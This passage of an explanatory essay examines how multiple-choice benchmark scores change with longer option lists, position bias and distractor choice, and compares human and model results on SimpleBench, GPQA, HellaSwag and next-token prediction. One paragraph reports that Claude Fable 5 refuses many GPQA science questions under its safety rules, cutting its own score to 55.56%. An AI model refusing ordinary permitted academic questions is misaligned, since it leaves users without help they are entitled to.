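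| HyperCLOVAX Think | 92.6% | 21.2% | 27% | 98.9% | 80.0% | 73% |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 81.2% | 14.0% | 12% | 99.8% | 71.4% | 95% |

Lee and Son conclude that scores on short lists can overstate a model's competence. They measure this with a "Bubble Index", the share of its four-option score that a model loses at a hundred options, after correcting both scores for guessing. In the full version, the index is 13% for Gemini 3 Pro and 77% for HyperCLOVAX. But a solver whose ability never changes can also have a high index, such as 49% for one that scores 97% with four options.

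The longer list can explain most of the largest falls, even if the models' ability stays constant. HyperCLOVAX lost 71 points in the full version, and the fixed-strength model predicts a loss of 65. EXAONE lost 67 points, against a predicted 70. Both were still about as good at telling a misspelt sentence from a correct one, but they had to do it against 99 distractors instead of three.

The predictions also tend to be low because they treat all 30 misspelt sentences as equally hard. A.X shows how much this can matter. Its score in the easy version, corrected for guessing, fell only from 97% to 95%, as we would expect from a model that reliably spots most of the errors and consistently misses a few.

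Only two of the ten scores are clearly below the prediction. EXAONE's 71% in the easy version is the more striking one. The fixed-trap model gives the lowest possible score for a solver that judges each option independently, and even that score is 95%. So the long list must have changed how EXAONE judged the sentences.

HyperCLOVAX's 21% in the full version is less clear-cut, since under the fixed-trap model, a score could be as low as 8%. But its decline is oddly sudden. It still scored about 52% with fifty options, above the 43% that the fixed-strength model predicts, and fell below that model's prediction only at a hundred.

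The exact scores depend heavily on the 30 misspelt sentences. Lee and Son's 95% interval for Gemini 3 Pro in the full version, which allows for a different choice of sentences, runs from about 77% to 94%. Their paper also gives this score as 82.7% in an appendix, without explaining the difference. Some answers marked wrong might also be correct. If all three spelling checkers had missed a mistake in one of the 750 sentences in the pool, that sentence would appear in about 13% of the hundred-option lists.

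### Is the problem the length of the text?

Listing a hundred sentences also makes the prompt longer, and language models can lose track of details in long texts. In the full version, the average prompt grew from 285 tokens with four options to 3,084 with a hundred.

Lee and Son separated the effect of prompt length from that of the number of options by adding irrelevant material without changing the options. They used a Korean passage about astronomy, its English translation, rows of symbols and a list of meaningless items, placed either before or after the question. This made even the four-option prompts about 2,000 to 3,000 tokens long. Scores still changed with the number of options in largely the same way, so length alone doesn't explain the drop in scores.

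HyperCLOVAX was an exception. In the easy version with a hundred options, it lost 48 points with the English passage in the worse of the two positions, and 2 with the meaningless Korean list. EXAONE lost 19 points with the English passage. The other passages were about as long, so the losses seem to come from the content of the added text rather than its length.

HyperCLOVAX and EXAONE also favoured sentences near the top of the list. In the full version with a hundred options, about 70% of HyperCLOVAX's answers and 60% of EXAONE's were among the first twenty. The Gemini models had no such *position bias*, even when they were wrong, and A.X slightly favoured sentences near the end.

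EXAONE's poor result in the easy version is also related to position. Its accuracy fell by about six points with each tenth of the list that the misspelt sentence moved down, although its answers weren't concentrated at the top in this version. A model that attends less to later options will do badly on long lists even if it can detect misspellings.

The shuffling may have exaggerated the damage. In the easy version, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 98% of the time, but only 11% of the answers it chose were in the first fifth of the list. The misspelt sentence must therefore have been there about 11% of the time, rather than the 20% expected from uniform shuffling. If the same was true in the full version, models that favour the top of the list were at a disadvantage, which might explain a few of the six points between HyperCLOVAX's actual and predicted scores.

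### Longer lists and other tasks

Lin and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, with lists of 5 to 160 options, and accuracy fell on every task as the lists grew. In their version of HotpotQA, the model picks the passage that fits a question, and in MIMIC it picks a diagnosis based on hospital records. In other tasks, it sorts scientific papers and products into categories. Most of the models were small open ones from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Phi families.

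Here are some of their results, with the fixed-strength prediction calculated from the five-option score:

| Model and task | 5 options | 160 options | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, HotpotQA | 99.3% | 91.2% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 95.3% | 62.2% | 34% |
| Phi-4-mini, HotpotQA | 88.0% | 28.7% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4, MIMIC | 98.5% | 77.5% | 62% |
| Phi-4-mini, MIMIC | 85.0% | 9.0% | 12% |

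Four of the five scores are well above the prediction, and the fifth is close enough that chance could explain the gap.

GPT-5.4 seems to be the newest general-purpose model with published results on lists this long, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. It scored 68% with 320 diagnoses and 49% with 640, compared with the fixed-strength model's predictions of 45% and 29%. However, those predictions are based on only three mistakes in 200 five-option questions. Allowing for luck in that small sample, the prediction for 640 options could be anywhere from 12% to 55%. The small open models were right less than 10% of the time with 640.

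Lin and colleagues also tested whether longer texts caused the drop in performance. They kept the number of options fixed and added up to 7,520 tokens of filler. Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better with the filler on HotpotQA. On MIMIC it lost 3.5 to 8.5 points, so length matters somewhat there, but far less than the number of options.

Asking Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B to reason step by step, criticise their own answers or compare options in pairs did not prevent the decline either. Both models are small, so the result may not hold for larger ones trained to reason.

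### Why does the right answer lose its lead?

Lin and colleagues scored each option by the logarithm of the probability that a model would write that option's number. They compared the correct answer's score with that of the strongest distractor. As the list grew, the correct answer's lead shrank, and on the longest lists the distractor scored higher on average for some models. The correct answer's score fell sharply, while the distractors' scores stayed fairly stable. The researchers conclude that the models become less confident in the correct answer, not that the distractors become stronger.

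But a model of constant ability would show the same pattern. The options' probabilities must add up to 100%, so each added distractor lowers the key's probability. It lowers the old distractors' probabilities too, but a longer list is also more likely to contain an unusually strong distractor, so the highest distractor probability doesn't fall as far. A shrinking lead therefore doesn't show that a model has become worse at comparing the key with any particular distractor.

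The bias towards early options is better evidence that long lists cause problems of their own. With 160 diagnoses to choose from, Llama-3.1-8B chose from the first fifth of the list 81% of the time, Phi-4-mini 69% and Qwen3-30B 46%. Lin and colleagues numbered the options backwards to test whether the models were just picking small numbers, but the bias towards the top of the list remained.

In another test, they found which distractor a model preferred when the key was absent, then inserted the key at different points in the list while keeping the distractors fixed. The later the key came, the more often the model kept choosing that distractor. The models' attention, a measure of how much each part of the text feeds into the model's calculations, did not match this pattern. Phi-4-mini gave more attention to later options but still tended to choose early ones.

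### Sorting in groups and reshuffling

If a long list causes some of the errors, splitting it up or changing its order should help, and Lin and colleagues tried both. In the first method, the model picks the best option from each small group, then picks again from new groups of winners until one option is left. In the second, the model picks an option from the whole list in each of several random orders, then chooses among its picks.

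Here is how Llama-3.1-8B did on HotpotQA with 160 options:

| Method | Accuracy | Average calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through the list | 57.5% | 1 |
| Small groups | 71.0% | 42 |
| Reshuffling | 76.5% | 5.8 |

Lin and colleagues report gains of roughly 20 points for both methods on both HotpotQA and MIMIC. A solver that always ranked the options the same way would gain nothing, because it would pick the same option however they were grouped or ordered. So if the gains are real, many of Llama's errors depended on how the list was presented.

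The reshuffling result is somewhat doubtful. When the researchers repeated it with five sets of random orders, accuracy averaged 54.4%, below the score for a single pass. They present this as a sign that the method is stable and don't explain why the average differs from 76.5%.

Grouping also has a weakness, because an option that loses in an early round is eliminated. The 42 calls are consistent with groups of five over four rounds. Llama answers 95% of ordinary five-option questions correctly, so if every round were that easy, the correct option would win all four about 82% of the time. It actually won 71% of the time, probably because every distractor in a later round has already beaten several others.

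Reshuffling the options may matter less on shorter lists. Khan, Tiwari and R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, averaged the answers of a small model, Laya, over five or ten orderings of 12 or 24 options. Averaging raised accuracy by at most 2.2 points, and none of the gains was clearly distinguishable from chance.

### How fast should accuracy fall?

The fixed-strength model is based on Luce's rule, which says that if every option has a fixed strength, adding a third option shouldn't change the odds between the first two. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested this on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Jev had to pick the label that described what a customer's message was about. The list at first held only the right label and its strongest rival, and the researchers then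 added up to 253 others.

Adding labels from unrelated subjects to reach 255 options typically changed the odds between the first two labels by a factor of almost three. Accuracy fell only from 85.3% with two options to 81.4% with 255. It fell by just 1.5 points when the researchers added the remaining labels from the same subject before any unrelated ones. The strongest rival was on the list from the start, and most of the added labels were easy to reject.

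The same experiment shows that a model can lose accuracy without scoring any option differently. Kev-4B, which scores each option separately, followed Luce's rule more closely than Jev did, keeping the odds between options almost exactly fixed. But its accuracy fell further when unrelated labels were added to the harder items, from 74.7% to 57.8%, compared with 72.9% to 62.7% for Jev.

Khan and colleagues measured how quickly Laya's accuracy fell as they increased the list from 2 to as many as 35 options. They looked at the odds of a correct answer, meaning the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones. Under the fixed-strength model these odds are inversely proportional to the number of distractors. Khan and colleagues allowed for a slower or faster fall with an exponent $c$:

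$$\frac{A}{1-A} = \frac{k}{(N-1)^{c}},$$

where $k$ is the odds with two options. The fixed-strength model has $c = 1$. For Laya, $c$ was between 0.68 and 0.88, which means that doubling the number of distractors cut the odds by about 38% to 46% instead of half. A curve fitted to lists of up to six options predicted accuracy with 16 to 24 options to within about one point on average. On a more varied set of labels, however, predictions beyond 12 options were off by 5 to 11 points.

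Laya is a small, specialised model, and another model wrote its test questions. But the same calculation gives similar results for much larger models. In Lee and Son's full version, $c$ is 0.75 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Lin and colleagues' data, $c$ is 0.80 for GPT-5.4 as the list grows from 5 to 160 diagnoses, and 0.68 to 0.79 for the three models on HotpotQA. If this held generally, a model that scores 97% with four options would score about 60% to 75% with a hundred similar ones.

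This doesn't always hold. In the full version, $c$ is only 0.52 for A.X but 1.10 for HyperCLOVAX, and it is also 1.10 for Phi-4-mini on MIMIC. HyperCLOVAX and Phi-4-mini each chose about 70% of their answers from the first fifth of the list, and this position bias may be why their accuracy falls faster.

### Smaller increases, and the case of MMLU-Pro

Shorter lists show the same contrast between models that work out an answer and models that choose among options. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, the wrong answers to school maths problems included numbers 5% or 20% away from the right one. GPT-4o's accuracy changed little when the number of options rose from five to eleven, but Gemma 7B's fell from 67% to 46%, close to the 45% that the fixed-strength model predicts.

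The kind of distractor also matters. In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose the moral of a fable. When they cut the options from eight to five by removing distractors that the model had never picked, GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 71.7% to 73.1%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 63.1% to 63.9%.

Adding plausible options can lower scores even when the list is already fairly long. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* took image questions with ten options each and merged the options from every three questions into a shared list of thirty. The paper's best MMMU-Pro score, from Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 51% to 41%.

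MMLU-Pro is still the best-known benchmark with a longer list of options. When Wang and colleagues created it in 2024, the leading models scored about 86% to 89% on MMLU, and the differences between them had become small. Models scored 16 to 33 points lower on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o dropped from 88.7% to 72.6% and GPT-4 Turbo from 86.5% to 63.7%, so the gap between them grew from about two points to nine.

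However, Khan and colleagues point out that MMLU-Pro changed the questions at the same time as the number of options. Wang and colleagues tried the old questions on eight small models and dropped the 42% that more than four models answered correctly. They then added new questions, which make up 43% of the final set. Many of these are university-level science problems.

We can't tell from the scores how much of the drop came from the longer lists. MMLU-Pro has 9.5 options per question on average. If GPT-4o were a fixed-strength solver, the extra options alone would lower its score to about 74%, which would explain almost the whole drop. If it either knew the answer or guessed, the extra options would lower its score only to 87%, and the harder questions would account for nearly all the rest of the drop.

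## Who scores higher where people and models took the same test?

Most tests with scores for both people and language models have short lists of answers to choose from. The exception is predicting the next word of a text, which amounts to choosing among about 50,000 options.

| Test | Options | Target of the wrong answers | People | Early model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleBench | 6 | Language models | 83.7% | 41.7% (2024) | 86.6% (2026) |
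| GPQA | 4 | People outside the field | 65% (experts), 34% (outsiders) | 39% (2023) | 93% (2026, on a subset) |
| HellaSwag | 4 | BERT-Large | 95.6% (vote of five) | 47.3% (2019) | 95.3% (2023) |
| Next-word prediction | about 50,000 | Nobody | 29% | 49% (GPT-3) | – |

On the three tests with short answer lists, the best models at first scored well below people, or well below experts in the case of GPQA. Within four years, the best models had matched or passed those human scores.

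### SimpleBench and its nine people

SimpleBench is the closest of the four to choosing the best answer among adversarial alternatives. One of its public questions describes someone adding ice cubes to a frying pan, minute by minute, while an egg fries in it. It gives some numbers and asks how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The answer is zero because the ice has melted, but a reader may try to calculate it from the numbers.

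SimpleBench has 213 questions with six options each, according to the *SimpleBench* page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks. The benchmark's makers write on their website that the questions cover space and time, social situations, and "linguistic adversarial robustness", their term for trick questions. Each model answers the whole set five times, and its score is the average. The prompt instructs the model to reason step by step and tells it that it always picks "the most realistic answer", which may help it notice a trick.

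*SimpleBench* was designed to be easy for people but not for the models of 2024. Philip claimed in *Simple Bench*, an early version of the site, that English speakers, including "smart highschoolers", could score over 90%. When the makers tested nine people without specialist knowledge, the average score was 83.7%. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better than humans* argues that earlier research on sentence comprehension also overestimated people, and that it underestimated models.

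When SimpleBench launched, people scored far higher than the best of 13 models, OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 41.7%. The test's traps worked well on weaker models. On the older leaderboard, GPT-4o scored 17.8%, close to the chance level of 16.7%, and GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%.

The gap then narrowed quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4% in late 2025. In June 2026, the newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko listed Anthropic's Claude Fable first with 81.9%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 79.6%. According to the introduction on SimpleBench's site, people outperform every model, but the top model it names is still Claude Fable.

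Two newer models have scored above the human baseline, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page from a company that makes an AI web browser. Its copy of the leaderboard from 8 September lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%. The ordinary GPT-6 Astra, at 83.6%, is level with people. Tabbit warns that it could not recheck these figures against the original, so they are less certain than the earlier ones.

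Even if the figures are right, they don't establish that the models are better. Tabbit reports that each of the nine people answered 25 randomly chosen questions, which makes 225 answers. If we treat these answers as independent, the 95% margin of error on the human score is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.837 \times 0.163}{225}} \approx 0.048,$$

or about five points either way. People's true average on these questions could be anywhere from 79% to 88%, and both leading models fall inside that range. The margin would shrink to the size of Claude Fable 5.1's lead, 2.9 points, only after about 620 answers.

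The real uncertainty is probably larger, because nine people are a small sample however many questions they answer. If their individual scores had a standard deviation of ten points, the margin of error would be almost eight points either way. Tabbit also reports that all nine were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and that nobody controlled for their general reasoning ability.

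The reported score of 83.7% is also inconsistent with 225 answers, since 188 correct answers would give 83.6% and 189 would give 84.0%. Perhaps someone answered more or fewer than 25 questions. If each person's questions were an independent random draw from the 213, about a third of the questions would have had no human answer, whereas the models answered every one. Epoch AI calls the baseline "provisional".

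None of this casts doubt on the 2024 result, in which people led by 42 points. By September 2026, the scores were too close to tell whether people or models did better. But SimpleBench's traps were designed with the models of 2024 in mind, and adversarial filters can become less effective against newer models, as SWAG's did when BERT arrived. A model's success on SimpleBench in 2026 therefore doesn't show how well it would do against wrong answers chosen because they mislead that particular model.

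### What the outsiders on GPQA lacked

GPQA's wrong answers are meant to fool people. LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard page that also describes related tests, describes GPQA as 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry, and reports that PhD-level experts score 65%.

David Rein and colleagues, who created GPQA in 2023, had five people check each question. Two had a doctorate in the question's field or were working towards one, and three were similarly well trained in a different field. The checkers from other fields could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. They scored 34%, nine points above chance.

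After the correction for guessing, the experts score 53% and the outsiders 12%. By the elimination formula from earlier, a solver who scores 34% on four options, as the outsiders did, can reject only about one distractor in four before guessing. The outsiders had years of scientific training, but they lacked knowledge of the field, and half an hour with a search engine didn't make up for that.

Part of this gap is by design, because Rein and colleagues paid question writers a bonus when experts got a question right and outsiders got it wrong. GPQA therefore shows that experts can write four-option questions on which knowledge raises scores by about thirty points, but not that it raises them that much on a typical test.

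The experts' score is surprisingly low. Some of their errors were slips they recognised once they saw the intended answer, and discounting those raises the score to 74%. The other errors may come from gaps in their knowledge or faults in the questions.

The best version of GPT-4 in the original study scored 39%, a little above the outsiders. Models now score over 90%, though usually on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. In June 2026, Doroshenko listed GLM-5.2 at 91.2%, the twelfth-best of 226 scores on one leaderboard.

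Claude Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, together scored slightly higher, at 93.18%. Claude Fable 5 refuses many science questions because of its safety rules, and the testing company Vals AI passed these to Opus. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score dropped to 55.56% when Vals AI counted the refusals as wrong answers, so Opus supplied about 38 of the 93 points. The lower score doesn't show how many of the refused questions Claude Fable 5 could have answered correctly.

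We can't compare these scores directly with the experts' 65%. Diamond consists mostly of questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most outsiders missed, so the original experts would score higher on it than on the full set, and the outsiders lower. HellaSwag has the same problem, because people's answers determined which items stayed in the test.

A cleaner comparison needs experts whose answers were not used to choose the questions. OpenAI recruited such a group in 2024 and reported that they scored 69.7% on Diamond. The best models of 2026 score more than twenty points higher, a much clearer lead than on SimpleBench.

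The models also lead people who answered only in their own field, so a model that does well in all three subjects is outscoring a team of specialists. One scientist who took the whole test, with equal shares of biology, physics and chemistry, would score about 44% overall if they matched Rein's experts in one subject and the outsiders in the other two.

### Why HellaSwag can no longer separate them

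In 2023, GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, within a third of a point of the human score. A newer model could hardly improve on that meaningfully, because the test seems to have a ceiling near this level.

Chizhov and colleagues' audit implies that a perfect judge would score about 95%, losing about four points on the 8.0% of items with more than one correct option and about one on the 1.1% whose marked answer is not the best. This estimate is rough, since the labels contain errors and the marked answer may often be slightly better than the other correct options. But it suggests that GPT-4 and the five-person majority vote behind the human baseline were both close to the highest score possible through understanding alone.

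A solver can beat that ceiling by learning what correct answers tend to look like. A small trained model scores 87% on HellaSwag without seeing the stems, so a future score of 98% might reflect skill at spotting patterns in how the test was made rather than better judgement about how a story continues.

### Choosing the next word from 50,000

Models easily beat people in a comparison with far more options. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) reports a test in which people did the task language models are trained on. Buck, Fabien and Lawrence, who were working with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ran the test. Each player saw the beginning of a random web page and guessed the next token. The player then saw the real token and guessed the one after it.

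The 60 players were Redwood staff and advisers or paid volunteers. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right, while GPT-3 got 49% right on the same texts. Even a model with 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, beat every player except one, who had guessed only 70 tokens. Practice didn't seem to help much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each scored between 26% and 32%.

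A language model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so picking the right one is in effect an item with N = 50,000. People picked the right token 29% of the time and GPT-3 picked it 49% of the time. Under the fixed-strength model, both would score above 99.9% on a four-option test with random distractors, so that test would barely separate them.

But the task isn't adversarial. Nobody chose the 49,999 wrong tokens to mislead, and most of them would be absurd in any given sentence. Only a handful are plausible, such as "large" when the real token is "big". Often one of these is just as good, and the correct answer is only the word the writer happened to use. The players also didn't have to read a list of alternatives. They typed a guess, as students do with a long menu, so they could be tempted only by wrong answers they thought of themselves.

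People are also new to a task that models are trained on extensively. One reader of the study pointed out that when we call a computer superhuman at the board game Go, we compare it with players who have trained for years and are among the best of many. No one has trained for years to predict tokens. Buck and colleagues note that prediction depends partly on guessing sentence structure and word choice, which matter less for most practical purposes than understanding the world.

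Their second experiment is closer to a test with distractors. Players saw two possible next tokens, the real one and another generated by a small version of GPT-2, and gave the odds that each was the real one. Thirty sets of answers covered 1,640 comparisons. People did worse than every language model in the experiment, including a toy model with only two layers.

That result is weaker evidence about people's judgement than it seems. The scoring penalised badly calibrated probabilities as well as wrong preferences, so players lost marks if they favoured the right token with too much or too little confidence. They could choose only from eleven ratios, and some found the scoring system hard to understand. The wrong tokens were also a language model's ordinary suggestions, not ones selected because they had fooled people or models.

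### Right once, or right every time

An average score doesn't show whether a solver misses the same questions every time. Claude Fable 5.1, which averaged 86.6% on SimpleBench over five runs, could have missed the same 13% of questions in every run or different questions each time. The human average doesn't show this either, because each person answered each question only once.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a Google DeepMind benchmark meant to measure this consistency, with 544 easy prompts in 136 families of four. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Both call for a written answer rather than a choice from a list.

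Each question family has a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). To pass a family, a model must answer all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, or sixteen times in total.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on the family measure. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try and passing 92.4% of families. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%.

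Scores on the family measure are inevitably lower, because all sixteen answers in a family must be right. If each of Astra's answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would get all sixteen right only 70% of the time. It did far better than that, so its mistakes must cluster in a few families that are difficult for it. This kind of clustering is also why scores fell less than the fixed-trap model predicts as lists grew longer.

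Astra can solve even the prompts it sometimes gets wrong, since all of the top five models solved every prompt at least once in four attempts. For most uses, a model that sometimes miscounts steaming mugs is easier to improve than one that always does, but a person who asks only once can't tell whether the answer is right.

According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), 316 of the 544 prompts include an image. Errors of visual perception, which have little to do with choosing among written options, made up 73% of all wrong answers. That includes 31% from misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% from miscounting objects. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text and symbols.

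People and models didn't take the exam in the same way. Faisal reports that four people each answered the seed questions once and averaged 90.8%, which is lower than the top five models scored on a single try, even though the selection of questions favoured people in two ways. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and every seed question in the final set had right answers from at least three of the four people.

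The comparison is still uneven, because the models' scores cover all 544 prompts and the people's cover only the seeds. The leading models are also newer than the five on the panel. The questions can't have been quite as easy as the exam's name suggests, because each seed was allowed at most one wrong answer, and an average of 90.8% then means that on about 37% of the seeds, one of the four people answered incorrectly.

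There is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%. If people's mistakes were independent, with a 90.8% chance of a right answer each time, they would get all sixteen answers right in only 21% of families. If each person's mistakes all fell in the same few families, the figure would be close to 91%. Repeating the questions wouldn't easily produce a comparable figure, because a person who sees the same picture four times will remember the earlier answer, while the model has no memory of its earlier attempts.

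## What would a fair test of people against models need?

Nobody appears to have given people and current models the same long lists of misleading answers. Anyone who tried would have to decide how to choose and present the distractors, whom to recruit, and how to establish the correct answers. A careless choice on any of these could determine whether people or models score higher.

### Choosing the wrong answers three ways

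No single set of distractors is neutral. If they all come from one solver's mistakes, that solver can score zero while an equally good one scores 97%. A fair test therefore needs three sets of distractors for each question. One is a random sample from a large pool of wrong answers, one comes from the answers in that pool that fool models, and one comes from those that fool people. People and models both answer the question with all three sets.

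The tester would find the traps by running a pilot in which each solver sees the key next to one candidate and picks the better one. The search has to be equally strict for people and models. A distractor that fools a particular model once will often fool it every time, whereas a group of people will rarely all fall for the same one. The pilot should therefore use a group of models as well as a group of people, and apply the same threshold to both, such as counting a candidate as a trap if at least three in ten solvers prefer it to the key.

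Weak traps can also look strong in a pilot by chance. Suppose 1,000 candidates would each fool 5% of people, and ten people judge each one. About a dozen candidates will fool three or more of the ten, but they will still fool only 5% of people in the real test. A second pilot with new people would remove most of them. Nobody from either pilot should take the test itself.

A tester who selects distractors with several different kinds of model is less likely to build the test around the quirks of one. In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues had trivia enthusiasts write 1,213 quiz questions while a program displayed its guesses, so that they could reword a question until the program failed. Questions aimed at a search-based program also lowered the scores of two neural networks, but questions aimed at a neural network barely affected the search-based program. Phang and colleagues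 also found that their filtering lowered the filter model's score more than any other model's.

Wallace and colleagues also tried 60 of the questions on people, who got 89.7% right, compared with 84.2% on ordinary championship questions. The difference could be due to chance. In a live match on questions aimed at the search-based program, a human team beat a leading quiz system by 300 points to 30. The same system had beaten a comparable team by 475 to 200 on ordinary questions. But nobody had written questions to fool the human team, so we can't tell whether the same effort against people would have reversed the result again.

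Finally, if the tester ranks the distractors and uses the best three for a four-option item and the best 99 for a hundred-option item, the average distractor gets weaker as the list grows. It is better to choose the 99 first and draw the shorter lists from them at random, so that any change in the score comes from the number of distractors and not their quality.

### Controversial pairs

Solvers agree on most items, and those items don't help rank them. In *Testing the Limits of Natural Language Models for Predicting Human Language Judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested which of nine early language models, from simple word-counting programs to GPT-2, best matched people's judgments of which of two sentences is more likely to occur.

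With 90 random pairs of sentences, the models agreed with each other 84.5% of the time on average, and judgments from 100 people could not distinguish between them. The researchers then searched for *controversial pairs*, which two models rank in opposite orders. For example, GPT-2 rated "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" as more likely than "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand", while another model, ELECTRA, gave the opposite ranking. All ten people who saw this pair chose the sentence about rust. With 360 controversial pairs, GPT-2 predicted people's choices significantly better than every other model except RoBERTa.

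The method is even-handed because it searches for disagreement regardless of who is right. It could also help in a test of people against models. Suppose a person and a model choose different options on 10% of items, and the model's answer matches the key on 60% of those items while the person's matches on the other 40%. The model leads by two percentage points overall, but by 20 on the disputed items.

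People were the judges in Golan and colleagues' experiment, but here they would be tested too, so outside experts would have to decide which answer is right when people and models disagree. A computer can easily find items on which two models disagree, but finding items on which people and models disagree requires a pilot group to answer all the items first.

### AdvScore

Another tool measures whether an item really is harder for models than for people. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, call it AdvScore. It builds on *item response theory*, which exam designers use to estimate the skill of each solver and the difficulty of each item together. The chance of a right answer is

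$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(\beta-\theta)}},$$

where $\beta$ is the solver's skill, $\theta$ is the item's difficulty, and $\gamma$ is how sharply the item separates stronger solvers from weaker ones. "Who founded Tbilisi?" is hard, but skill helps. "What is a capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the US state, so even a skilled solver may give an answer that the key doesn't accept, and $\gamma$ is close to zero.

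The score of an item is

$$\text{AdvScore} = \frac{\mu}{1+\delta}\,(1+\kappa).$$

Here $\mu$ is the probability that a skilled person answers correctly minus the probability that a skilled model does, where "skilled" means above the average of one's own group. The penalty $\delta$ grows when highly skilled people differ in their chances of getting the item right, and $\kappa$, which runs from 0 to 1, rewards items that separate solvers well. The item favours people if the score is positive and models if it is negative.

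Sung and colleagues calculated AdvScore for four collections of questions that were meant to be adversarial. Their own collection, AdvQA, scored 0.31, and the quiz questions from Wallace and colleagues scored 0.13. FM2 and Bamboogle scored −0.07 and −0.21, which means they were easier for models than for people. The scores also changed as models improved. Wallace and colleagues' questions were the most adversarial of the four for the models of 2020 but had lost much of their difficulty by 2024, and FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022. A tester therefore has to recalculate AdvScore with current models.

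AdvScore is more useful for checking the three sets of distractors than for choosing items, because keeping only high-scoring items would build in worse results for models. The score should be clearly higher for the set aimed at models than for the set aimed at people. If the two scores are about the same, either the selection has failed or most of the same distractors fool both people and models.

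AdvScore also cannot replace checking the answer key. The average $\delta$ in the four collections was between 0.01 and 0.11, so the penalty for disagreement reduced scores by about 10% at most.

### Showing both sides the whole list

A model that scores options one at a time is doing a different task from a person who reads them all. One question in ARC, a test of school science, asks which of several things "most likely has the greatest mass". A model that sees only the option "puppy" can't sensibly judge whether it is correct, because a puppy is heavier than a lizard but lighter than a horse. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, used GPT-4o to sort the questions and estimated that 31% of those in ARC Challenge, the harder part of the test, are hard to answer without seeing the other options.

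Testers had often scored each answer option separately. When Borchmann put all the options in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on ARC Challenge rose from 64% to 93%, so much of the difficulty had come from the testing method.

This also exaggerated the apparent progress of models. Meta reported 57.4% for its Llama 2 70B model and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B. Borchmann tested both models with the options scored separately and with all of them visible, and concluded that Meta had changed its method between the two. The newer model was 7 points better with separate scoring and 12 points better with all the options visible. So the change of method accounted for about two-thirds or more of the reported 35-point improvement.

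Showing a model all the options at once, rather than one at a time, can determine whether it outscores people. On OpenBookQA, another science test, people score 92%. Llama 3.1 70B scored 48% when it saw one option at a time and 89% when it saw them all, and Qwen 2.5 72B reached 96% with all the options visible. Showing all the options also raised Llama's accuracy by 24 points on Social IQa, where some researchers had taken low scores as evidence that models lack social common sense.

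People and models also need to be tested with the same answer format. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) looked at reports in which AI companies describe safety tests of their models. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no scores for human experts, so Reed and colleagues added some from other publications. But on a test about laboratory work with viruses, the experts had to pick every correct option, while the model had to pick only one.

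The two versions differ enough that the easier one can hide progress. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on the easier version, but when they had to find all the correct options, o1 scored 35% and o3 44%.

Both sides should also see the options in a new random order each time. The tester should record the order and check that the correct answer appears equally often in every part of the list. Otherwise a solver that favours the top of the list could score higher or lower for reasons unrelated to the questions.

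Which aids to allow is less obvious. A model that writes thousands of words of reasoning is in effect taking notes, so a person without scratch paper is at a disadvantage. Sorting the options in small groups or reshuffling them can raise a model's score, and a person can do something similar by crossing out options or making a shortlist.

One solution is to run the test twice. In the plain version, people have paper and models can write out their reasoning, but neither has any other aid. In the open version, both may search the list, rearrange it and go through it as often as they like. Both should have the same web access, and it is safest to give them none, since a search might turn up the answer key.

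### New questions

Even without web access, a model may have seen published questions during training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), a study of six models, found that 13.8% of MMLU questions had probably leaked this way. Rewording questions lowered the models' accuracy by 7 points on average, and by almost 20 in law and ethics.

Rewording can also make a question less clear, so memory may not explain all of that drop. In their BenchMarker audit, Balepur and colleagues found that models correctly answered 85% of the MMLU questions that were online and 75% of those that were not. But teachers may be more likely to post easy questions, and on several other benchmarks models did better on the questions that were not online.

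These doubts are hard to resolve afterwards. New questions that nobody has published avoid most of them, though only until the tester releases them.

### Describing the people

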